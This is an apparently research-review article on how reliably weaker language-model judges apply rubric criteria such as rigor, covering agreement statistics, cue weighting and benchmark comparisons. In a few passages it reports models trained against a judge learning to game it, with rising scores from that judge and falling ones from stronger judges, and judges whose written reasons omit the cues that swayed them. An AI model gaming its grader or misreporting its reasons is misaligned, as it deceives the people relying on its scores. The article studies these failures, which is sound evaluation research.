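# Whether weaker AI judges faithfully apply criteria about reasoning quality and method

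## What the judge is asked to do and what counts as applying a criterion faithfully

Language models grade a large share of the answers that other language models produce. The grading model, called the judge, scores an answer or compares it with another. Researchers adopted judges because expert graders are slow and expensive, and because the programs that mark multiple-choice tests cannot mark proofs, essays or research plans. Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet, sometimes with scoring levels. Some criteria specify what the answer must contain, while others name a quality, such as rigor or a sound method, and leave the judge to assess it. When the judge is less capable than the model whose answer it grades, it is uncertain whether its scores reflect that quality or the answer's length, confidence and polish.

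Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, distinguish binary criteria (met or unmet), ordinal criteria (a scale of ordered levels) and nominal criteria (categories without an order). Their software sends the judge one criterion at a time and collects a verdict with a short explanation. It then adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and divides by the highest possible total. Criteria with negative weights deduct points for listed faults. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), requires a rubric to be explicit, structured, divisible into independent units, and verifiable, meaning that separate graders could check each criterion and reproduce the result. A criterion like "the proof is rigorous" is hard to make verifiable.

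The research questions in *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level science tasks, have rubrics worth ten points. A judge model, GPT-5, awards the points, and an answer needs at least seven to count as a success, so one or two misjudged items can change the result. Rubric scores are also used in training, as Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. A grading error does more damage there, because training pushes a model towards whatever raises its score.

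Cost is the main reason to use a weaker judge. A rubric only has to be written once, but every answer from every model has to be graded. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) therefore uses a frontier model once, to read an exam and extract the questions and rubrics, and cheaper models for all the grading. The benchmark *GIM* (2026) sends every response to five judges, most of them small or inexpensive models such as GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

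### Answer-key criteria and open criteria

In an invented exercise for a university analysis course, students must prove that the integral of e⁻ˣ cos(x/n) from zero to infinity tends to 1 as n grows. The obvious approach is to take the limit inside the integral, where the cosine tends to 1 and leaves e⁻ˣ, which integrates to 1. But swapping a limit and an integral is not always valid. A function equal to n between 0 and 1/n, and to zero elsewhere, has integral 1 for every n, although its value at each point tends to zero. The dominated convergence theorem permits the swap if a single function with a finite integral bounds all the integrands in absolute value. Here e⁻ˣ is such a function.

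A rubric for this exercise might contain the criterion "states that swapping limit and integral needs a dominating function". This is an answer-key criterion, meaning that it states the content and the judge only has to find it in the answer. The judge needs enough vocabulary to recognise a paraphrase, but very little mathematics. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, uses only criteria of this kind. A model splits each official answer into items that can be checked with a yes or no. For a question on the role of the molecule ATP in muscle contraction, the items check whether the answer says that ATP supplies energy, mentions the separation of the cross-bridges, and names the proteins actin and myosin.

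"The proof is rigorous" is an open criterion. To apply it, the judge has to work out what each step relies on, check that the conditions of each theorem hold, and decide which omissions are acceptable at this level. Suppose an answer cites dominated convergence by name and uses the constant 1 as the dominating function. The bound holds, but its integral over this range is infinite, so the theorem does not apply. The answer therefore fails the open criterion, even though it meets the answer-key one. A judge that does not check the integral may wrongly call the proof rigorous because it cites the right theorem in the right place.

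A proof can also be rigorous without meeting the answer-key criterion. The integral has an exact value, n²/(n² + 1), and a student who derives it can let n grow in that formula without swapping the limit and the integral. This proof is fully rigorous but never mentions a dominating function. Answer-key criteria are easier to apply partly because they fix one route in advance, but this is a real drawback when another route is also valid. Nagl (2026) reports in *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, that German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible solution wrong for departing from the expected one. For *QEDBENCH*, a study of judges on university-level proofs, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) likewise told their expert graders to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whatever its method.

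A criterion can be open even when its wording isn't vague. Aich and colleagues distinguish "subjective" criteria, which use unexplained words such as "clear" or "comprehensive", from "ungrounded" ones, which require a check without giving the judge the means to do it. Their example of an ungrounded criterion comes from a rubric for thirty invoices, which awards ten points if the "totals are correct". To apply it, the judge must compute all thirty totals.

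A rubric writer can narrow the gap with what Aich and colleagues call anchors: thresholds, examples of passing and failing answers, or explicit decision rules. "Count the proof as rigorous if it names a dominating function and shows that its integral is finite" is much easier to apply than "rigorous" alone, but a judge following it would fail a student who computed the integral exactly instead. Most real criteria fall between a single undefined term and an explicit rule, so it is useful to ask how much of the assessment the rubric's author has already done.

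### What makes a judge weak

A weak judge is less capable at the task than the model that wrote the answer or the rubric. The same judge can be weaker than one of these models but not the other. In Lin's main experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna, the small tier of its family, grades with rubrics that the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol extracted, but some of the answers it grades come from Luna itself. That design tests whether a model can apply a stronger model's rubric more than whether it can follow an argument beyond its own ability. A model that was the best available judge when a study ran may also be weak compared with the models whose answers it would grade a year later.

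Size, reasoning effort and skill at the task are easily confused. Size, usually approximated by price tier, is a property of the model. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much text the model works through before it gives a verdict, and the same model can run at several levels. Lin varies tier and effort separately to show the influence of each, using judges from two model families at low, medium and high effort. The definition of a weak judge depends on skill at the task, which neither size nor reasoning effort guarantees. The definition also has to distinguish skill at solving problems from skill at grading, since Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that proficiency at solving problems does not ensure reliable grading.

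### Sensitivity to substance and invariance to presentation

A judge applies a criterion faithfully if its score changes when the quality named by the criterion changes, and stays the same when only the presentation changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure this with two probabilities. Invariance, S, is the probability that the judge's verdict stays the same after an edit to the answer that leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, R, is the probability that the judge's verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict.

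Whether an edit changes substance or only presentation does not depend on how much text it alters. In the invented proof, replacing the dominating function e⁻ˣ with 1 ruins the argument, though it alters only one expression. Recasting the whole proof as numbered steps under headings alters nearly every line without changing the mathematics. The classification does depend on the criterion. Making a text more formal is a change of presentation if the criterion is rigor, but a change of substance if the criterion is tone.

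Both S and R are necessary because a judge can trivially get a perfect score on either one alone. A judge that gives every answer the same mark scores S = 1, because no change of length, layout or confidence changes its mark, and R = 0, because no error does either. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit scores S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues refuse to merge the two numbers because their average is one half for both judges. Constant judges are also a practical worry. Lin remarks of one set of questions that a judge giving everything 0.85 "is very stable", and stability looks like a virtue in a reliability study.

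R doesn't measure the direction of the change. A judge that failed a sound proof and then passed the version with the planted error would count as sensitive, even though both verdicts were wrong. A faithful judge must lower the score when the substance gets worse.

The same two requirements appear in work on reward models, which score answers during training. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) alter answers to raise or lower one real quality, such as factual accuracy, and train the model to prefer the better version. They also place pairs of answers under an unrelated question and label each pair a tie, so that differences that no longer matter stop affecting the score.

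Layout and word order can safely be treated as presentation, but length is harder to classify because added words tend to add claims. Chen and colleagues dropped both of their length-changing edits after human annotators could not agree that the edits preserved the meaning.

### Measures of agreement

Many studies compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts on the same, unedited answers. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match, but it is misleading when most verdicts are the same. Suppose experts mark 90 of 100 criteria as met and the judge marks all 100 as met. Raw agreement is 90%, even though the judge could have given its verdicts without reading the answers.

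Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each grader kept their own rate of "met" verdicts but assigned them at random. In the example, both would choose "met" with probability 0.90 × 1.00 and both "unmet" with probability 0.10 × 0. So pₑ is 0.90, the numerator is zero, and kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The result depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, also describes a version in which each grader tosses a fair coin, so pₑ is 0.5 and the same useless judge would score 0.80.

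The leniency rate is the share of the answers experts failed that the judge passes. Gonzalez and colleagues use it for proofs, counting a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 as a pass, and pair it with a harshness rate, the share of sound proofs that the judge fails. For open criteria, the leniency rate is often the most informative measure, because a judge that grades on appearance would pass fluent but flawed answers. The three invented judges below all agree with the experts on 90 of the same 100 criteria, and their leniency rates are calculated over criteria instead of whole answers.

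| Invented judge | Unmet criteria passed (of 10) | Met criteria failed (of 90) | Raw agreement | Kappa | Leniency rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything as met | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Makes as many errors each way | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 50% | 72% |
| Errs mostly towards "unmet" | 1 | 9 | 90% | 0.59 | 10% | 90% |

Balanced accuracy, in the last column, averages the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it over kappa for choosing judges, partly because kappa shifts with the mix of cases. The last judge in the table is right nine times in ten on both kinds of criterion and has a kappa of 0.59. On a set with 50 met and 50 unmet criteria, the same accuracy would give it a kappa of 0.80. Kappas from studies with different pass rates are therefore not directly comparable, and *LLM Judges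 Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa for this reason. Raw agreement and kappa also differ in real data. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

When judges score on a scale, many studies report the correlation between their scores and the experts', which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the two rise and fall together. Correlation is unaffected by constant errors. Nagl points out that it can be perfect even if every grade is three points too high, an error that doesn't affect a ranking but can change who passes.

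The absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation is stricter than the consistency form. Lin describes the absolute-agreement form as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers rather than differences between judges. The consistency form ignores constant offsets between judges, so if it is higher than the absolute form, some judges are systematically more generous than others, as Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation*. Either form can fall just because the answers all received similar scores. When a study computes the correlation among judges alone, a high value means that the judges are interchangeable, which could happen even if they all made the same mistakes.

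Experts are an imperfect standard for open criteria. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and a single professor's grades had an intraclass correlation of only 0.58 with the others'. A judge's agreement with an expert is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how well the experts agreed with each other.

### What each kind of study can establish

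Theoretical work can explain when a judge would gain by relying on surface cues, such as length or confident tone, but it cannot establish how often real judges do so. Comparisons with experts measure how often judges and experts agree on realistic answers, but not why they agree. If the better answers also tend to be longer or tidier, a judge that scores only length or tidiness will agree with the experts fairly often. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections.

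Controlled edits give more direct evidence of what causes a judge's verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing tool from the research organisation RAND that makes two kinds of edit. Some change an answer's spacing, indentation, wording or length, and a faithful judge should keep its score each time. Others rewrite the answer so that it clearly violates the rubric, which should flip the verdict. Experiments that edit only the style measure invariance, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would pass them perfectly. Planting flaws tests sensitivity, but only to the kinds of flaw planted, and a judge that catches a blatant violation may still miss a proof's use of a dominating function with an infinite integral.

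Some judges receive a reference answer, the correct or official solution, alongside the answer they grade. Removing it shows how much of a judge's accuracy came from matching the answer to the reference and how much from its own assessment. Statistical analysis of scores can show whether marks for rigor, clarity and completeness move together more than the answers warrant, or whether several judges make the same errors. Identifying which scores were wrong also requires expert verdicts or answers with a known flaw.

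## Why a judge that cannot check an answer may rely on its appearance

A judge that can follow only part of a proof can use the proof's presentation as evidence about the rest. Careful mathematicians often write carefully, so standard terminology and an orderly layout make it somewhat more likely that the proof is sound. As long as this connection holds, a judge that gives these cues some weight will make fewer errors than one that ignores them. The cues deserve more weight when the judge can check less of the argument.

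### An illustration with numbers

A simple model makes this precise. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. The true quality of answers follows a standard normal distribution, so an average answer has quality 0 and most answers lie between −2 and +2. The judge gets two readings of each answer. Its check of the substance gives the true quality plus a random error, and so does the surface cue. If the errors are normal and independent, the most accurate estimate weights each reading by its precision, which is one over the variance of its error:

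estimate = (check/v₁ + cue/v₂) / (1 + 1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the error variances of the check and the cue. The 1 in the denominator is the precision of the prior, and it pulls every estimate towards the average.

Psychologists use this rule to describe how people combine noisy sensory signals. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested how closely nine language models followed it when estimating length, position, distance and duration. More accurate models generally matched the rule more closely, but GPT-5 Mini combined text and images inefficiently despite near-perfect accuracy on text. None of the tasks involved grading, so the rule is better read as a standard of sensible behaviour than as a finding about judges.

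Suppose a capable judge has a check variance of 0.25 and a cue variance of 1. The precisions are then 4 and 1, and the weights are 0.67 for the check and 0.17 for the cue. A weak judge has the same cue variance but a check variance of 4. Its weights are 0.11 for the check and 0.44 for the cue, so it gives presentation four times as much weight as substance.

Now both judges grade a flawed but polished answer, with a check reading of −1 and a cue reading of +2. The capable judge's estimate is about −0.33, which is below average, and the weak judge's is about +0.78, which is above average. With the check at −1, the weak judge rates an answer above average once the cue exceeds 0.25, while the capable judge would need a cue above 4.

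The weak judge's weighting isn't a mistake. Adding the cue to the check lowers its expected squared error from 0.80 to 0.44. The capable judge's error falls much less, from 0.20 to 0.17.

### When polish stops tracking quality

These weights are right only while better work tends to be more polished. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that this relationship can reverse. They measured the complexity of writing by the length of its sentences and words. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among preprints without signs of help from a language model, but with a lower chance among preprints with such signs. Review scores at a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Publication is a rough proxy for merit, and the method for detecting a language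 model's help makes errors. Still, a judge that had learned from older papers to respect complex prose would give positive weight to a cue that now deserves negative weight.

Training can make the problem worse. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against a judge that does not reason before its verdict earned steadily higher scores from it, while their scores from a stronger judge began to fall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar divergence even with a stronger judge in training, so a weak judge isn't the only possible cause. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The gains were mostly on criteria that ask whether something is present or complete, and these criteria were associated with longer answers that made more claims.

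Training a model on people's preferences may also make its errors harder to find. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to school mathematics problems that judges had accepted before seeing the working. After seeing the working, the judges caught 72% of these errors in answers from an early version of a small model, but only 60% once the model had been trained on preferences. Zhu and colleagues suspect that more fluent writing removed useful warning signs. However, rewriting the working of several models in a more professional or structured style had small effects that varied between benchmarks, so fluency may not fully explain the drop.

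Their comparison with human readers fits the illustration better. Judges that answered directly were right 55% of the time without the working and 85% with it. The 19 undergraduates, who could solve many of the problems themselves, were right 84% of the time without it and 81% with it. These results show that a reader who can't check the answer independently depends far more on what the author supplies. They aren't evidence of reliance on polish alone, because the working contains substance as well as style.

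### Threshold and discrimination

A judge may pass a flawed proof because it cannot tell the proof from a sound one, or because it approves almost anything that isn't plainly wrong. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions made on noisy evidence, keeps these apart. A judge's discrimination is how well it separates good answers from bad ones, and its threshold is how much evidence it needs before it approves. If H is the share of sound answers that the judge passes and F is the share of flawed answers that it passes, which is the leniency rate, then discrimination is

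d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a standard normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge that passes sound and flawed answers equally often has a d′ of 0. The threshold is c = −½(z(H) + z(F)), which is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one.

Accuracy depends on both how well a judge distinguishes sound answers from flawed ones and how lenient it is. The University of Birmingham's teaching text *Signal Detection Theory* compares two observers who are both right 80% of the time. Applied to judges, the example has one passing 80% of sound answers and 20% of flawed ones, for a d′ of 1.68. The other passes 98% of sound answers and 38% of flawed ones, for a d′ of 2.36. The second judge is more lenient but distinguishes the answers better, and on an equal mix of sound and flawed answers a neutral threshold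 would raise its accuracy to about 88%. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pair among models that had to decide when to use a software tool. Their accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool and the other used it far too often.

The table below illustrates what a stricter pass mark can fix. Sound answers have quality +1, flawed ones have quality −1, and the judge passes any answer whose estimated quality exceeds the pass mark. In the rows marked "uniform", every author has learned to polish their answers, so the cue is +2 for every answer, but the judge still uses its old weights.

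| Judge | Polish | Pass mark | d′ | Sound answers passed | Flawed answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | Tracks quality | 0 | 4.47 | 99% | 1% |
| Capable | Uniform | 0 | 4.00 | Nearly 100% | 16% |
| Capable | Uniform | 0.33 | 4.00 | 98% | 2% |
| Weak | Tracks quality | 0 | 2.24 | 87% | 13% |
| Weak | Uniform | 0 | 1.00 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Weak | Uniform | 0.89 | 1.00 | 69% | 31% |

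When every answer is equally polished, the polish adds 0.89 to each of the weak judge's estimates, so the judge passes everything. Raising the pass mark by 0.89 cancels this bonus, and the judge then fails most of the flawed answers. But it also fails 31% of the sound ones, and no other pass mark would make it more accurate on an equal mix of sound and flawed answers. Its d′, which measures how well it separates the two, is still 1, because only a better check could raise it.

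AI judges differ widely in how strict they are by default. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), several models scored 977 Brazilian essays on a scale of 0 to 1000, and their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human marks to 189 below. *OSReward* (2026), which covers judges of agents that operate computers, found that a large group of judges accepted almost everything, while a smaller group caught more failures but also rejected some successes.

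Stricter instructions seem mainly to raise a judge's threshold for accepting an answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect. With a bare prompt, 81% of the judges' errors were wrong answers marked as correct. With a long and detailed prompt, the share fell to 52%, but accuracy barely changed because the judges also rejected more correct answers. However, the judges were given the correct answer to each question, so stricter instructions could have a different effect when the criteria are open. The study also took most of its own labels from the judges' majority verdict.

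A stricter threshold helps only if the old one was too low. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested 17 models with instructions to act as strict markers on two computer-science exams. Seven became more accurate on the exam where most of the models had been too generous, but none improved on the other exam, where they had not been too generous.

Telling a judge to be strict sometimes hardly changes how readily it accepts answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a judge told to approve only answers it was certain were fully correct still accepted 68% of the answers from one model and 76% from another. Researchers could make it much stricter only by requiring a higher probability of "Yes" before counting an answer as accepted.

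Threshold and discrimination are also harder to separate in practice than the formula suggests. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) expected a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to shift only the threshold, but it also changed discrimination. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence is equally spread for good and bad answers, but Cacioli found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. When the spreads differ, changing the threshold alone can change the calculated d′.

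### A limit on saving expert labels

Researchers who only need a model's average score can also correct for a biased judge by having it grade many answers, asking experts to grade a small random sample of them, and using that sample to estimate the judge's average error. They then subtract this error from the judge's average score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculated how much expert labour this can save in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

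Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can replace at most a fraction ρ² of the expert labels without making the corrected estimate less precise. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, an evaluation that would need 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

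High agreement with the experts doesn't remove the limit. In the previous section's invented example, the answers met 90 of the 100 criteria and each of the three judges agreed with the experts on 90, so the condition applies to all three. The judge that marked every criterion as met could save no labels. The judge that made five errors in each direction could save at most 20% of them, and the judge that mostly erred by marking met criteria as unmet could save at most 39%.

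The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Judge and experts give pass-or-fail verdicts, and the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time.
- Researchers sample the answers at random, and their estimate must have no systematic error.
- The method of correction does not model which prompts the judge tends to get wrong.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Otherwise a comparison between the judge's agreement rate and the model's success rate says little about which is more capable.

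Dorner and colleagues extended the factor-of-two limit to graded scores, though only for the standard method of correction. They also showed that the limit rises when the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most four. In their experiments with pass-or-fail scores, the factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Later work such as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and false passes into the estimate.

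The theorem applies whether the judge's errors come from surface cues, such as polish, or from chance. It doesn't limit how well a judge can grade one particular answer. The last assumption matters most for rubrics, because an answer-key criterion can make grading much easier than answering, and then the theorem's limit may not apply.

### Predictions and a rival explanation

A judge's written reasons are a poor guide to whether it relied on surface cues. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached irrelevant labels to answers, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and the labels shifted the verdicts. None of the judges' explanations mentioned them. The cue-weighting model does, however, predict four results that researchers can test by changing the answer or the judge's materials:

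- Edits that only improve the style raise scores, especially from weak judges. In the illustration, one extra point of polish adds 0.44 to the weak judge's estimate and 0.17 to the capable judge's.
- Planted flaws that leave the style alone have little effect on a weak judge. A flaw that lowers the check by two points costs 0.22 with the weak judge and 1.33 with the capable one.
- Capability matters more once researchers remove the reference answer. The reference gives every judge a more accurate check, so strong and weak judges score alike while they have it and diverge when they don't.
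- Scores for separate criteria, such as rigor and completeness, move together more than the answers warrant, because the same polish raises all of them. This is a form of the halo effect, in which an overall impression pulls separate scores together.

Weak judges might also disagree with experts because they read the criteria literally and don't know conventions that the experts never wrote down. Mathematicians who grade an analysis exam know that exchanging a limit and an integral without justification can invalidate a proof, while skipping a line of algebra usually doesn't. If the rubric lists only "rigor", a judge could notice the unjustified exchange but treat it as no more serious than the skipped algebra.

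Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges often identified substantial flaws in a proof and passed it anyway. The leniency persisted when the judges could answer only pass or fail, so partial marks were not the cause. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the judges had trouble turning their analysis into the right verdict. These results are hard to explain if the judges couldn't see the flaws, but the cue-weighting model allows polish to outweigh a flaw that the judge has noticed.

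Literal reading explains a case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), on essays for the Thai bar exam, less well. GPT-5.4 Mini repeatedly noted that a candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, but awarded a mark that the scale reserves for a correct conclusion with good reasoning. This contradicted the written standard, and the correct conclusion seems to have swayed the judge, rather than polish or a missing convention.

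The two explanations suggest different experiments. If judges don't know the conventions, adding them to the rubric should help them tell better answers from worse ones, and changing only an answer's style should not change their scores. If they cannot check the substance, a fuller rubric will help only where it spares them part of the checking.

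## How closely judges agree with experts on professional and research tasks

Experts also disagree with one another, so the most useful studies report agreement between experts as well as agreement between experts and the judge. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) measured both in *PRBench*, which covers law and finance. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work and on questions from clients, each with 10 to 30 criteria. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and three judges marked whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion.

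| Grader | Kappa with an expert | Macro F1 with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The F1 score for a verdict such as "met" is the harmonic mean of the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the expert also gave and the share of the expert's "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. Macro F1 averages the scores for the different verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did about as well as a second expert, scoring slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower on both. o4-mini achieved this even though some of the answers it graded came from a stronger model, GPT-5, which was one of the two top scorers on the benchmark. Akyürek and colleagues made o4-mini their standard judge because it was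 cheaper to run.

### Expert agreement as a yardstick

A kappa of 0.60 looks low until we allow for the experts' own errors. Suppose that every criterion has one right verdict, that the answers meet half of the criteria, and that all graders err independently and equally often in both directions. The expected kappa between a grader who is right with probability a and another who is right with probability b is then

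κ = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

On these assumptions, a kappa of 0.589 between two equally good experts means each is right about 88% of the time. By the same formula, o4-mini would be right about 89% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 85%. A judge that never erred would reach a kappa of only 0.77 with these experts.

The agreement between experts is therefore not an upper limit on a judge's agreement with them. A judge could exceed it if it were more accurate than the experts or if it repeated their mistakes. The formula rules out repeated mistakes, but real graders may well make them.

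A judge can also be poor at applying one kind of criterion and still match the experts overall. The PRBench rubrics favour answer-key criteria, because Akyürek and colleagues asked for criteria that cover a single point, have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information a grader needs. One of their examples deducts points if an answer discusses section 355 of the US tax code when that section is irrelevant. A judge can apply this without knowing any tax law. Criteria in other categories, such as the handling of uncertainty, probably require more judgment from the grader, but the kappas pool all categories.

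Pooling answer-key and open criteria could hide a serious weakness in judging the open ones. In a hypothetical set of rubrics, 80% of the criteria are answer-key, 20% are open, and the answers meet half of each kind. A judge agrees with the experts on 85% of the answer-key criteria, for a kappa of 0.70, but on only 60% of the open ones, for a kappa of 0.20. Its overall agreement is 80% and its overall kappa is 0.60, almost exactly the kappa for o4-mini.

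*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on longer and less structured work. Three commercial research agents, which search the web and write reports, each answered 101 questions, and nine annotators marked the 303 reports against rubrics written entirely by people. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked the same reports. With yes-or-no verdicts, their macro F1 with the annotators ranged from 0.72 to 0.76. Sharma and colleagues put the gap to the best human agreement at 12 to 17 percentage points or more. All three judges were leading models at the time, so the gap isn't simply a result of using cheap models.

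When the graders could also choose "partially satisfied", macro F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of this drop comes from simply having a third option, since random guessing scores about a half with two balanced verdicts and about a third with three. But the extra verdict also leaves more to the grader's judgment on each criterion, because the grader has to decide how much is enough for partial credit.

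The wording of the criteria also mattered. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised macro F1 by one to three points, but having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant or emphasised. A longer rubric helps a judge only if it still describes the standard that the experts applied.

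### Smaller and cheaper judges

The gap between strong and weak judges is much wider in some other tests. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 decisions about whether an answer met one requirement of its instructions. On the easier set, the small open models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B reached balanced accuracies of 64% and 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The much larger gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B reached about 90%. Size doesn't explain the whole difference, because Qwen3-8B, a newer small model, reached 82%.

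Pan and colleagues didn't run the small models on the harder set. Even some well-known large models did badly on it. GPT-4o's score fell from 84% to 56%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 56%. Others scored much higher, with gpt-oss-120b at 76%, Gemini 3 Pro at 83% and o3 at 85%.

These scores measure agreement with other models as much as with people. Pan and colleagues started with requirements on which four strong judges had disagreed when marking a whole checklist at once. The judges then marked each requirement separately, and the items on which all four agreed became the easier set. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. Pan and colleagues kept an item for the harder set only if these two models agreed, which gives o3 an advantage on that set. Human annotators checked 160 items from across the benchmark and agreed with the labels on 85%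 of them (kappa 0.70), so some of the judges' apparent errors are probably errors in the labels.

A fairly small judge can come close to human graders when a stronger model has written checks for each problem in advance. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Xie, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 write a short list of these checks for each mathematics problem after comparing correct and flawed solutions. One problem is to find xy + 1/(xy), given x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. Its checks include whether the student multiplies the equations to get 12, expands the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and concludes that the answer is 10. Another check is for the common mistake of leaving out the 2.

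The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, only had to find these steps in the solution. It agreed with human marks on 89.3% of 664 such items (kappa 0.76). Two of the study's authors supplied the human marks, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with outside experts.

Xie and colleagues also used the judge's verdicts to train an 8-billion-parameter model, and repeated the training with different judges. The trained model averaged 72.5% on six mathematics benchmarks with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and 71.0% with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Both results beat the 69.0% from an earlier method that gives each solution a single rubric score. But training also rewarded correct final answers, which could have made up for some of the smaller judge's mistakes.

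Many rubrics ask for a score on a scale instead of a series of yes-or-no verdicts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared five methods for this kind of grading. It used expert-graded material from four areas: persuasive essays, long answers about biology, biology tasks for AI agents, and attempts to get harmful content out of a model. The simplest method gave the judge a single rubric. The others presented the rubric as a list of items, broke it into finer criteria, had a language model refine it, or used software to optimise the prompt.

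The single rubric worked best, reducing the average distance between the judge's scores and the experts' by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with baseline judges. In several cases, the judge using it was at least as accurate as people without expertise, at less than a thousandth of the cost. But matching non-experts is a less demanding standard than agreeing with an expert as closely as a second expert would, and the human comparison was only a small pilot.

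Breaking the rubric into finer criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 82% when it marked one requirement at a time and 70% when it marked the whole list at once. The tasks may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues' requirements were already separate, but an essay's grade depends on how its strengths and weaknesses combine, which a judge may miss when it scores them one by one. Dev and colleagues still suggest trying a list of items with small models or long sets of criteria, though it had no consistent advantage overall.

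### Agreement on more open criteria

Pan and colleagues also compared how accurately four judges checked whether an answer included specified content and whether it met more general quality requirements. Accuracy on the quality requirements was five points lower for o3-mini, four for gpt-oss-120b and two for Qwen3-235B, and about the same for GPT-4o. These differences are small, but the benchmark probably understates them because it leaves out cases that o3 and DeepSeek-R1 could not agree on, and quality requirements are likely to produce more of these. Explicit requirements can also be hard to check, for other reasons. GPT-4o, for example, was right only 61% of the time when checking whether items were in the required order.

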